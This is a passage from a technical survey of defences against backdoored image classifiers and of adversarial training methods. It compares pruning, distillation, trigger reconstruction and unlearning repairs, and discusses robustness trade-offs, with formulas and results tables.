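Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) looks for neurons that are fragile rather than inactive. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) starts from the observation that small, harmful changes to a backdoored network's neurons tend to push its predictions on clean images towards the attacker's class. The method multiplies each neuron's weights by a mask between 0 and 1, and chooses the masks to minimise

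α × clean loss + (1 − α) × clean loss under the worst small change to the neurons

The defender then deletes the neurons with the lowest mask values. In *Neural Polarizer*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested ANP against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, using 2,500 clean images. Average clean accuracy fell only from 92.95% to 92.75%, but the attacks still succeeded 23.00% of the time on average, ranging from 1.54% for WaNet to 84.82% for the Trojan attack. On Tiny ImageNet, ANP reduced average clean accuracy from 56.47% to 42.64%.

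*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), or NAD, fine-tunes one copy of the backdoored network, the teacher, on clean images. A second copy, the student, then trains on the same images with an extra loss term that pulls its attention maps towards the teacher's. An attention map combines the activations of all the channels in a layer to show which parts of the image produce the strongest response. Because the teacher started out backdoored, it may keep some of the backdoor. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, instead attribute NAD's remaining failures to matching only maps of the same order. Their method also matches the relations between maps of different orders.

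NAD is also sensitive to how the defender alters the clean images during training. Mirroring is usually harmless on CIFAR-10, but it can change the meaning of a traffic sign. In *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied NAD with its default settings to a GTSRB traffic-sign model with a *BadNets* backdoor, and clean accuracy fell from 97.69% to 15.19%.

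### Reconstructing the trigger with Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse assumes that a small patch is enough to send any image to the attacker's class. For each class t, it looks for the smallest such patch. The patch has a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel:

patched x = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

The search chooses m and Δ to minimise

average cross-entropy loss of the patched images for label t + λ × Σ |m|

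The first term rewards patches that produce the label t, and the second penalises their size. The algorithm adjusts λ so that the patch works on more than 99% of the clean images.

The defender then compares the patch sizes using the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a size from the median. If the median size is 100 pixels and this deviation is 10, a class with a patch of 25 pixels has an anomaly index of

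|25 − 100| / (1.4826 × 10) ≈ 5.1

Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger patch for each class and flags a class if its patch is smaller than the median and its anomaly index is above 2. To repair the model, the defender adds the reconstructed patch to 20% of the images in a clean sample, keeps the correct labels, and fine-tunes the model on the sample for one epoch. In tests on six models, this reduced the attack success rate from at least 97.0% to at most 6.7%. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.6 percentage points, on traffic signs.

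The reconstructed trigger does not have to match the real one exactly for unlearning to work. For one Trojan face recogniser, the reconstructed mask had size 311, compared with 3,481 for the original, and was in a different part of the image. Unlearning the reconstructed patch still reduced the real trigger's success rate from 99.9% to 3.7%. Pruning worked less well with this inexact reconstruction. After Wang, Yao and colleagues deleted the 30% of neurons that responded most to the reconstructed patch, the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

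Large triggers and multiple target classes can defeat the outlier test. In 32 × 32 pixel images of traffic signs, it missed square triggers larger than 14 × 14. It also became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 classes had their own backdoors, although the reconstructed patches were still correct. A defender could therefore unlearn the patches for every class without using the test. With all 43 classes backdoored, doing so reduced average attack success to 2.83%.

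### Unlearning the worst shared change

Implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning, or I-BAU, needs neither a target class nor a patch-shaped trigger. Zeng, Chen and colleagues look for a single change δ that does the most harm when added to every clean image, and train the weights θ to resist it:

minimise over θ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of H(δ, θ)

H(δ, θ) = average loss of the network on the images x_i + δ with their correct labels y_i

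The same δ applies to every image, as with a fixed trigger, whereas each adversarial input has its own δ.

Simply alternating between finding δ and training against it gave erratic results, partly because the search rarely finds the worst δ. I-BAU corrects for this. Each round has three steps:

1. Start with δ = 0 and increase H by gradient ascent, keeping the l2 size of δ within C.
2. Estimate how δ would respond to a small change in the weights.
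3. Update the weights against the gradient ∇_θ H + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_δ H.

The first part of this gradient is the direct effect of the weights on the loss. The second is their indirect effect through δ, with the response given by

∂δ/∂θ = −(∇²_δδ H)⁻¹ ∇²_δθ H

An example with single numbers for θ and δ shows what the correction does. Let H = θδ − δ²/2 and θ = 2. The worst δ is 2, where the correct gradient for θ is also 2. If the search stops early at δ = 1, the direct part of the gradient is only 1. The indirect part is the response of δ to θ, which is 1, times ∇_δ H, which is also 1. Adding it restores the correct total of 2. In a deep network, I-BAU only approximates the response, so the correction is not exact.

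I-BAU took 6.8 seconds on average to reduce attack success below 20% on CIFAR-10, compared with 385 seconds for Neural Cleanse. In a test with a Trojan trigger and 100 clean images, it cut attack success from 99.96% to 4.00%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 84.92% to 76.9%. With 50 images, Zhu, Wei and colleagues got clean accuracy between 64.6% and 70.3% across three attacks, two of which still succeeded more than 98% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, average attack success after I-BAU was 69.09% even with 5,000 clean images.

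*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (SAU, 2023) searches for a separate change to each image that makes the backdoored network and the copy under repair give the same wrong label. It then trains the copy to give the correct label, or at least a different one from the backdoored network's. In one test, this reduced the success rate of the *BadNets* attack from 99.98% to zero and clean accuracy from 45.4% to 39.95%. The repaired network labelled only 6.27% of triggered images correctly and gave the rest wrong labels other than the attacker's target.

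### Four repairs on the same models

Wang and colleagues applied four of these repairs to the CIFAR-10 models they used to test MMAC. Before repair, every attack succeeded more than 94% of the time, and clean accuracy was about 90%. Each cell shows attack success, recovered accuracy and clean accuracy, in per cent.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | NAD | Fine-pruning | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 63.72 / 31.98 / 88.49 | 2.92 / 79.88 / 81.28 | 55.53 / 19.25 / 90.73 | 3.16 / 84.59 / 89.62 |
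| *BadNets* | 28.13 / 62.03 / 87.86 | 5.52 / 81.31 / 86.52 | 86.49 / 10.91 / 91.83 | 2.45 / 85.49 / 89.74 |
| Blended patch | 71.01 / 25.84 / 87.10 | 1.92 / 86.43 / 87.07 | 84.44 / 14.47 / 92.78 | 6.61 / 82.45 / 87.87 |
| WaNet | 99.64 / 0.30 / 72.25 | 18.03 / 65.33 / 82.39 | 0.37 / 83.03 / 90.71 | 4.62 / 81.95 / 87.93 |
| Input-aware | 86.10 / 11.24 / 81.81 | 5.96 / 72.07 / 79.92 | 4.09 / 86.04 / 90.71 | 1.62 / 80.59 / 89.37 |
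| Clean-label | 20.72 / 83.85 / 68.37 | 10.54 / 76.11 / 82.76 | 13.81 / 74.60 / 84.57 | 35.59 / 56.95 / 86.69 |

Fine-pruning almost eliminated WaNet but hardly affected *BadNets*. Neural Cleanse was more effective against *BadNets* than WaNet, but *BadNets* still succeeded 28% of the time. On the WaNet models, Neural Cleanse lowered clean accuracy by almost 19 points without stopping the attack. NAD reduced every attack's success rate to below 20%, but clean accuracy fell by 4.5 to 10.7 points. I-BAU best balanced backdoor removal against accuracy, losing only 1.3 to 3.7 points, but the clean-label attack still succeeded more than a third of the time.

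The comparison has some flaws. Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning had ten times as many clean images as MMAC, NAD had four times as many, and I-BAU had twice as many. The attack success and recovered accuracy reported for Neural Cleanse on the clean-label attack add up to more than 100%, so at least one figure must be wrong.

Other studies also rank the methods differently. After fine-pruning, the *BadNets* attack still succeeded 86.49% of the time here and 96.66% in tests by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, but only 0.84% in tests by Zhu, Wei and colleagues. The network, the training settings and the clean data can evidently matter as much as the choice of method.

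### How much clean data, and from where

ANP needs fewer clean images than I-BAU. When Zhu, Wei and colleagues cut the number from 500 to 50, clean accuracy after ANP on a *BadNets* model fell from 91.53% to 85.57%, and attack success stayed below 6%. I-BAU reduced clean accuracy to 65.41% even with 500 images. Neural Cleanse can fail completely when it has too few clean images. In tests by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, it reduced the Trojan trigger's success to 6.53% with 2,500 clean images and 25.66% with 500, but did not reduce it at all with 100.

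The source of the images mainly affects clean accuracy. Wei and colleagues held back 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set before training the backdoored models, then compared these images with three substitute sets of the same size. The substitutes were images with altered brightness, images from generative models, and ImageNet photographs reduced to CIFAR-10 resolution. The table shows attack success and then clean accuracy, in per cent, for *BadNets*.

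| Clean images | Fine-tuning | ANP | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from training | 1.90 / 88.72 | 1.28 / 89.03 | 0.68 / 86.79 |
| Altered brightness | 1.57 / 88.23 | 0.28 / 86.91 | 1.73 / 87.58 |
| Synthetic | 3.23 / 86.19 | 0.46 / 88.44 | 0.42 / 88.50 |
| From ImageNet | 1.67 / 76.42 | 0.00 / 82.74 | 0.78 / 79.87 |

Images from every source removed this simple backdoor, but fine-tuning on the ImageNet photographs left the model 12 points less accurate than fine-tuning on the held-back images. This gap was about half as large with ANP, which makes smaller changes to the network.

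Fine-tuning on clean images that the model had already seen in training preserved accuracy best, but it worked poorly against the Blended attack. Unfamiliar images worked better against that attack. Wei and colleagues suggest that they move the weights further from their backdoored values. This shift can also reduce accuracy on clean images.

Their remedy, guided input calibration, adjusts each clean image before the repair so that the backdoored network is more confident of its correct label. On the ImageNet photographs, it raised clean accuracy after fine-tuning from 76.42% to 85.06%, and attack success fell slightly. For images of the attacker's class, calibration could raise confidence by adding the trigger. The method limits each pixel change to 0.1 of the full range, but a faint trigger like the chessboard could fit within that limit. Wei and colleagues report that the adjusted images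 did not look poisoned.

### Logit-Margin Repulsion

Logit-Margin Repulsion (LMR), from 2026, identifies the attacker's class without reconstructing the trigger. Yang and colleagues train a copy of the network to mislabel clean images until its accuracy is close to chance. This damages ordinary recognition more than it damages the backdoor, so the copy tends to favour the attacker's class. They then pick the class to which the copy gives the highest average log-probability, which was correct in every test.

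The repair then trains the original network on clean images from the other classes. With z_c as the logit of the suspect class and z_y as the logit of the true class, the loss is

cross-entropy + max(0, z_c − highest other logit + 3) + 0.25 × max(0, highest logit except z_y − z_y + 0.5)

The middle term pushes the suspect class's logit at least 3 below the highest logit among the other classes. If these logits are 4 and 6, the gap is only 2, so the penalty is 1. The last term keeps the true class's logit above those of the other classes. This phase ends when accuracy on the suspect class is close to chance, or after a set number of steps.

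A second phase restores the suspect class. It deletes the inputs to the final layer whose weights for that class changed most, then fine-tunes the rest on all the clean images. The deletions are meant to stop this fine-tuning from reviving the backdoor.

Yang and colleagues justify the gap with a bound. If a trigger changes the inputs to the final layer by v, it can raise the suspect class's margin by at most

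‖w_c − w_b‖ × ‖v‖

where w_c and w_b are the final-layer weights of the suspect class and its strongest rival. A gap at least this large on every clean image would stop the trigger. But the defender cannot calculate v without the trigger, so the value of 3 comes from experiments. In the unrepaired model, moreover, the suspect class was typically already 6 to 8 below its strongest rival on clean images, and the trigger still worked. A minimum gap of 3 therefore cannot explain the repair by itself. Measurements after the first phase showed that the trigger also moved the final layer's inputs less, and less directly towards the suspect class.

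On CIFAR-10, with 1% clean data and a ResNet-18, LMR reduced average attack success over nine ordinary attacks from 96.80% to 0.53%. Average clean accuracy fell by 0.5 points, compared with 5.4 for I-BAU, 5.8 for NAD and 6.3 for fine-pruning. LMR's average loss was small partly because accuracy rose on two of the backdoored models, and its largest loss was 2.2 points.

LMR also works against backdoors that an attacker has trained to stay dormant until someone compresses the model. In one such network, the trigger worked only 0.40% of the time before compression and 99.99% of the time after half the channels were removed, so a buyer who tested only the full network would have found nothing wrong. Yang and colleagues applied each repair before compressing the network. The results below give attack success and then clean accuracy after compression, in per cent.

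| Compression | No defence | Fine-pruning | NAD | I-BAU | LMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding weights to 8 bits | 99.73 / 91.62 | 84.00 / 90.98 | 1.12 / 91.22 | 10.24 / 89.81 | 0.47 / 91.15 |
| The same, with the attack trained on a clean model's outputs | 99.58 / 93.74 | 8.52 / 92.30 | 19.70 / 92.41 | 10.33 / 89.75 | 0.14 / 91.86 |
| Removing half the channels | 99.99 / 81.74 | 83.01 / 83.59 | 27.34 / 78.22 | 76.17 / 87.08 | 1.54 / 84.08 |

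LMR performed less well in further tests of the channel-removal backdoor. Across three networks and five compression rates, attack success after LMR was below 1% in only six of 15 cases, and it reached 12.93% on a VGG16, an older convolutional network. LMR also lowered the clean accuracy of the uncompressed networks by 4.4 to 7.4 percentage points.

Against ordinary backdoors, the effect on accuracy varied with the network. On a VGG16, it ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.1. MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, lost 2.2 points when the attack was *BadNets*. An image transformer lost between 0.3 and 3.0 points on a 12-class subset of ImageNet. Attacks on the transformer succeeded less than 1% of the time in all four tests, but it correctly labelled only 67.58% of images with the Blended trigger, compared with 94.00% of clean images.

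### Choosing a repair

For a defender with a few hundred clean images and access to the weights, LMR has the best published results, and it took 22 seconds on one graphics card. But the evidence comes from its developers, and the tests cover only backdoors with a single target class. LMR also flags a suspect class in every model, including an unpoisoned one. If several classes may be targets, I-BAU is a reasonable alternative for a dataset with few classes, but a poor choice for one with many classes, given its results on Tiny ImageNet.

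When the only clean images come from a different source, ANP is a safer choice than fine-tuning because it loses less accuracy. Calibrating the images first should reduce the loss further. A defender who cannot train at all can still prune inactive channels, which only requires running the network on clean images. However, an attacker who expects this pruning can evade it.

Neural Cleanse is most useful when the defender wants to see a likely trigger, for example to search logs for past attacks. It becomes slow as the number of classes grows. In timing tests by Zhu, Wei and colleagues, it took 15 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with one minute for I-BAU, and almost 12 hours on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 15 minutes for I-BAU.

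As with clipping, defenders should measure accuracy on images not used in the repair, because the repair can lower accuracy even in an unpoisoned model. If the model will later be compressed or fine-tuned again, they should repeat the tests on the final version, because these changes can activate a dormant backdoor or restore one that was removed.

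## Training a classifier to resist adversarial inputs

A network trained normally on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data labels about 95% of clean images correctly, but almost none when an attacker can change every pixel value by up to 8/255. The most established defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images with their correct labels. It takes several times as much computation as normal training and usually lowers accuracy on clean images. The size of that drop depends heavily on how large the changes are that the defender trains for.

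### Training on the worst change to each image

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the most harmful altered version of each image:

minimise over θ the average over training images of [maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

Here f_θ is the network, y is the correct label of image x, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss and ε is the perturbation budget. The maximisation finds the worst change δ for each image, and the minimisation adjusts the weights θ to withstand it. Because the worst change depends on the weights, training has to search for it again at every update.

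Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). For an l-infinity budget, each step changes every pixel value by the same amount:

new value = trim(old value + α × sign(gradient))

The gradient is the rate at which the loss rises with that pixel value, and α is the step size. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, use the common settings of ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. In units of 1/255, one step might change three pixel values like this:

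| Original value | Before the step | Gradient | After moving by 2 | After trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 127 | +0.30 | 129 | 128 |
| 40 | 37 | −0.02 | 35 | 35 |
| 253 | 254 | +1.10 | 256 | 255 |

The first value stops at 128 because the budget allows a change of at most 8, and the third stops at 255 because that is the maximum pixel value. The second moves the full 2 units despite its tiny gradient, because an l-infinity attacker has no reason to use less than each value's full allowance.

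Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. With ten steps, training needs about eleven pairs of passes per batch, ten to find the perturbations and one to update the weights, compared with one pair in ordinary training.

Taking a single large step instead reduces this to about two pairs, but it can cause catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how accuracy against PGD then collapses to almost zero within a few epochs, while accuracy against the single-step attack rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. One network that overfitted this way resisted single-step changes of 6/255 but often failed at 2/255, because it had learned to withstand only changes of particular sizes. The paper's remedy is to vary the step size, using gradients that training already computes. Single-step training needs testing against PGD throughout,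 since the single-step attack will not reveal the collapse.

Wang, Ding and Wang reduce memory use instead. In an image transformer, they found that 5% of the weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial training. Updating only a small set of such weights gave higher robust accuracy on that network than updating every weight, and nearly as high on two others. The method still calculates the full gradient, so it doesn't reduce computation.

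### How TRADES weighs clean against robust accuracy

The basic objective has no term for clean images. A 2019 method called TRADES adds one and gives the defender a weight, β, to balance the two aims:

minimise over θ the average of [ℓ(f_θ(x), y) + β × maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x), p(x + δ))]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ:

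KL(p, q) = Σ p_c × ln(p_c / q_c)

The divergence is zero when an attack doesn't change the network's output. It doesn't depend on the correct label, so it rewards consistency even when the network is wrong.

Suppose two networks classify the same image in a two-class task. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image but only 0.4 under attack, so the attack succeeds. Network B gives it 0.8 on the clean image and 0.7 under attack, so it still classifies the image correctly.

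| | Clean loss | Divergence | Total with β = 0.2 | Total with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.105 | 0.551 | 0.215 | 1.207 |
| Network B | 0.223 | 0.026 | 0.228 | 0.275 |

Network A has a lower loss than network B when β = 0.2 because it is more confident on the clean image, even though it misclassifies the attacked image, but network B has the lower loss when β = 2.

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, measured the same effect with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 2 lowered clean accuracy from 91.49% to 81.92% and raised robust accuracy against PGD at 8/255 from 3.31% to 41.50%. Some papers divide by the weight instead of multiplying by it, so in those papers a larger weight means less robustness.

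In these tests, however, adjusting the training budget was a better way to get a little robustness than lowering the TRADES weight. Basic adversarial training with a budget of 1/255 gave higher clean accuracy (93.09%) than TRADES with a weight of 0.2, and much higher accuracy against PGD at 2/255 (76.80% compared with 27.58%).

### Choosing the training budget

The table shows how Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 models performed on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks that is stronger than PGD alone. Each of the first five rows is for a separate model trained for one budget. All figures are percentages.

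| Training budget | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09 | 27.78 | 2.21 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | 83.65 | 71.31 | 41.12 | 7.12 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 82.85 | 75.03 | 51.65 | 17.95 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 80.64 | 74.22 | 56.07 | 26.78 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 74.32 | 68.10 | 56.97 | 31.29 |
| All five (TCN) | 93.85 | 84.25 | 73.92 | 54.66 | 25.28 |

Training against changes of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by 2 points and raised accuracy against changes of that size from 27.78% to 83.65%. Training against larger changes helped less. Going from 4/255 to 8/255 raised accuracy at 8/255 by 4.5 points, but lowered clean accuracy by another 4.4 points and accuracy against the smallest changes by 6.3 points. A defender who expects only small changes therefore loses accuracy by training for large ones. Clean accuracy fell further on CIFAR-100, from 75.42% to 55.62%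 when training for 8/255.

The last row is a single model, the Threat Conditional Network (TCN), that takes the budget as a second input. A small added network turns ε into a scale Γ and a shift B for each channel, and the main network's activations become

(1 + Γ(ε)) × activations + B(ε)

During training, the method picks a budget at random, finds a perturbation within it and trains the network to resist that perturbation. For this model, it picked a budget of zero three times out of seven and each of the other four budgets once out of seven.

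The TCN row shows results when the model is given the true test budget. An attacker would not disclose this, so in practice the defender has to fix the setting in advance. When Hou and Liu fixed it at zero, clean accuracy was 93.85% but accuracy against PGD at 8/255 was 11.68%. When they fixed it at 8/255, clean accuracy was 87.44% and accuracy against PGD was 45.16%, both better than the 84.07% and 43.10% of the model trained only for 8/255.

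Under AutoAttack at 8/255, TCN's accuracy fell to 25.28%, 6 points below the specialised model's, and on a larger network the gap was 13 points. These figures contradict Hou and Liu's claim that TCN matches or beats the specialised models under every attack. PGD evidently missed many input changes that fool TCN, so the PGD results overstate TCN's robustness.

### Larger networks and newer objectives

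Two recent methods try to improve accuracy on both clean and adversarial images by changing the training objective. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) found that successful attacks on an adversarially trained network changed the logits less than failed attacks did. They argue that training suppresses these changes too much and leaves the boundary between classes in the wrong place. Their method, RPAT, adds a penalty that makes the logits change steadily between the clean image and the altered one. If a logit is 6 on the clean image and 2 on the altered one, it should be 4 halfway between them.

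RAAT, the training method in *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), uses smaller perturbations for images so close to a class boundary that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can change their predicted label. It does so because varying the size of the perturbations on these images during training affected clean accuracy but hardly affected robust accuracy. RAAT also takes two versions of each image, such as a cropped one and a mirrored one, and trains the network so that its prediction for a blend of their perturbed copies matches the same blend of its predictions for the clean versions.

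The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, first on clean inputs and then under AutoAttack at 8/255. WideResNet-28-10 is a much larger network than ResNet-18.

| Training method | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic adversarial training | 82.92 / 46.74 | 87.49 / 50.96 |
| TRADES | 79.67 / 47.62 | 85.35 / 51.88 |
| RPAT | 83.20 / 48.00 | Not tested |
| RAAT | 83.69 / 47.94 | 87.54 / 51.76 |

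With basic adversarial training, the larger network improved both clean and robust accuracy by more than 4 points. On the small network, RPAT and RAAT each added less than 1 point of clean accuracy and about 1 point of robust accuracy. On the large one, RAAT added almost no clean accuracy. Network size therefore mattered more than the choice of objective, although Hou and Liu note that the benefit of size tends to level off as networks get wider.

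Wang and Liu also combined RPAT with ReBAT, which averages the weights from many points in training, and CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into each other. A WideResNet-34-10 trained with all three reached 87.57% clean accuracy and 55.79% under AutoAttack, compared with 86.66% and 55.64% without RPAT.

### When to stop, and whether to add data

Adversarial training can overfit if it runs for too long. Robust accuracy then keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. To guard against this, researchers usually save the network at intervals and keep the version that does best against PGD on validation images.

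For RPAT on CIFAR-10, the best saved version scored 48.00% under AutoAttack, and the final version scored 47.60%. Wang and Liu present this small gap as evidence that RPAT overfits little, so early stopping may help other methods more. Other training details can matter too. A ResNet-18 with basic adversarial training for 8/255 scored 46.74% under AutoAttack in Wang and Liu's tests but only 31.29% in Hou and Liu's. This difference is larger than any between the objectives in the table, and overfitting during Hou and Liu's 200 epochs may account for part of it.

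More data can also reduce overfitting. Robust classifiers can need far more examples than ordinary ones, but some of the extra examples can be unlabelled. Wang, Ye and colleagues analyse a simple case with two bell-shaped classes in d dimensions, where one labelled example can be enough to train an accurate ordinary classifier. In this case, the gap between ordinary and robust error grows with d, but about √d unlabelled examples can close it, up to a constant factor.

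A defender can use an ordinary classifier to label extra photographs, or a generative model to produce synthetic images of each class, and then run adversarial training on the enlarged set. Attackers can plant poisoned images among photographs collected from the web, so those photographs need the same checks as the original data.

### Mixing a robust classifier with a standard one

A defender who already has a robust network can recover some clean accuracy without retraining it. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combine its class probabilities with those of a standard network:

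mixed probabilities = (1 − α) × standard + α × robust

MixedNUTS relies on the tendency of robust networks to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Standard networks can be almost certain of a wrong label under attack, so the method discards their confidence and assigns a probability of 1 to the class they predict.

When the two networks disagree, the robust one wins only if its probability for its own class exceeds its probability for the standard network's class by more than

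(1 − α) / α

With α = 0.6, this threshold is about 0.67. Suppose the standard network correctly labels a clean image "dog", while the robust one gives "cat" 0.5 and "dog" 0.4. The gap of 0.1 is below the threshold, so the mixture predicts "dog". If an attack then makes the standard network predict "bird" while the robust one gives "dog" 0.85 and "bird" 0.05, the gap of 0.8 is above the threshold, so the mixture still predicts "dog". When α is 0.5 or less, the threshold is at least 1, so the robust network can never override the standard one.

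Attackers can also defeat the mixture without changing the robust network's label, by fooling the standard network and pushing the robust network's confidence below the threshold. MixedNUTS makes this harder by transforming the robust network's logits to widen the gap in confidence between correct and incorrect predictions. The transformation has three parameters, and neither network needs retraining.

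On CIFAR-100, Bai and colleagues raised clean accuracy by 7.86 points over a leading robust model and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy, measured under attacks they had adapted to the mixture. This is a much better trade-off than changes to the objective achieved, although the defender has to run two networks for every prediction. The defender can also adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy after deployment by changing α.

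### Why robustness to one kind of change may not carry over

A network that resists l-infinity changes can still fail against l2 changes, and vice versa. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, an l-infinity attack of size ε can lower the correct class's margin by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. An l2 attack of size ε can lower it by at most ε times the l2 norm of the weights. The effect of each attack therefore depends on how the classifier spreads its weights over the image's 3,072 pixel values.

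| Weights | Largest drop, l-infinity 8/255 | Largest drop, l2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One weight of 20, all others zero | 0.6 | 10.0 |
| All 3,072 weights equal to 0.1 | 9.6 | 2.8 |

With a margin of 5, the first classifier resists only the l-infinity attack, and the second resists only the l2 attack. Training against one of these attacks does not penalize the weakness that the other exploits.

Neither budget covers small shifts and warps such as WaNet's. Defenders can train against several kinds of change at once, but Hou and Liu note that the aims conflict, so gains against one kind tend to reduce performance against another. The same problem arises when defenders use adversarial training against backdoor triggers.

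### What adversarial training does to backdoors

Adversarial training can make a backdoor easier to plant. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) planted a clean-label backdoor by marking 5% of the training images with a small patch, and compared the results of ordinary and adversarial training.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
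| MNIST | 99.1 / 98.8 | 17.2 / 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0 / 79.3 | 64.1 / 99.9 |
| ImageNet | 72.4 / 55.5 | 3.9 / 65.4 |

Adversarial training raised attack success from 15.2% to 88.9% when 1% of the CIFAR-10 images were marked. Weng and colleagues attribute the increase to the features the networks learn. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint patterns that a small change can erase. A bold patch survives such changes and appears only with the target label, so the network learns to rely on it. The NeurIPS meta-review of the paper (2020) found this narrower explanation clearer than a general trade-off between the two kinds of robustness.

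Later experiments confirmed that the effect depends on the trigger and the kind of training. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, also found that l-infinity training strengthened a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10 at perturbation budgets up to 12/255. At 16/255, attack success fell to almost zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. Spatial adversarial training, which moves pixels instead of changing their values, stopped the patch attack with a much smaller loss of accuracy, probably because it distorts the patch. Spatial training worked poorly against the Blended attack, which l-infinity training stopped easily.

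| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | Ordinary | 94.82% | 100.00% |
| *BadNets* patch | Random spatial changes | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| *BadNets* patch | Spatial adversarial | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Blended | Ordinary | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Blended | Random noise | 86.92% | 56.86% |
| Blended | l-infinity adversarial, 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |

A defender doesn't know the trigger in advance, so Gao and colleagues combined spatial training with l-infinity training at 2/255. Across seven attacks, average attack success fell from 97.24% to 2.44%, but average clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. The decoy shortcut lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points in its own tests, so adversarial training gives up a lot of accuracy if the only goal is to stop backdoors. The 2/255 budget is also well below the 8/255 that defenders usually want against adversarial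 inputs. The later journal version of the paper by Gao and colleagues reports that spatial training could still fail against a patch when the attacker mislabelled 10% of the training data.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) gives a theoretical reason why adversarial training can sometimes expose a backdoor. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to an image of a stop sign and labels the copy "speed limit". If the trigger is within the perturbation budget used in training, adversarial training requires the network to label everything near the original image "stop", including the triggered copy, which the training data labels "speed limit". No network can satisfy both requirements, so with enough poisoned images the training loss stays high, and the defender can detect the attack. A bold patch exceeds an l-infinity budget of 8/255, so it creates no such conflict.

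This reasoning does not cover clean-label attacks such as *Narcissus*, which create no conflicting labels. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) reports that adversarial training at 8/255 and several other defences weakened clean-label attacks, with some loss of accuracy. But *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) found that adversarial training did not reduce the success of Grond, whose trigger is itself a kind of adversarial perturbation, on any of three networks. A trigger can also be a whole type of picture that belongs to none of the classes. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) planted such backdoors in a set of models, some of them adversarially trained, and the attack success rate was close to the models' accuracy.

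Adversarial training also affects other backdoor defences. Weng and colleagues applied Tran and colleagues' spectral filter to the activations of a CIFAR-10 network that had been adversarially trained on data poisoned with a clean-label patch. When half of the target class was poisoned, 50.1% of the images the filter removed were poisoned, and when a tenth was poisoned, 10.6% were. Removing images from that class at random would have done about as well. The filter did better on an ordinary network, but that test used mislabelled images, so the type of attack may explain part of the difference.

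Neural Cleanse, by contrast, worked better after adversarial training. With a complex watermark as the trigger, it reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained network, but only from 99.7% to 39.3% in an ordinary one, though the two tests again used different kinds of poisoning. A defender who has to train adversarially on untrusted data should therefore still check the finished network for a backdoor, and Neural Cleanse is a reasonable first choice for patches and watermarks.

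## Why resisting adversarial inputs costs accuracy

Adversarially trained networks have lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same design. *VanillaBench* (2026) confirms this across published models. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some argue that the most accurate way to classify images relies on patterns that an attacker can easily change, so any robust classifier must be less accurate. Others argue that a classifier could be both accurate and robust, but that current training methods and datasets are not good enough to produce one, so better training or more data could eliminate the loss.

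### A task where the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y the rest of the time.
- Each of d weak features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = 3/√d.

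If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

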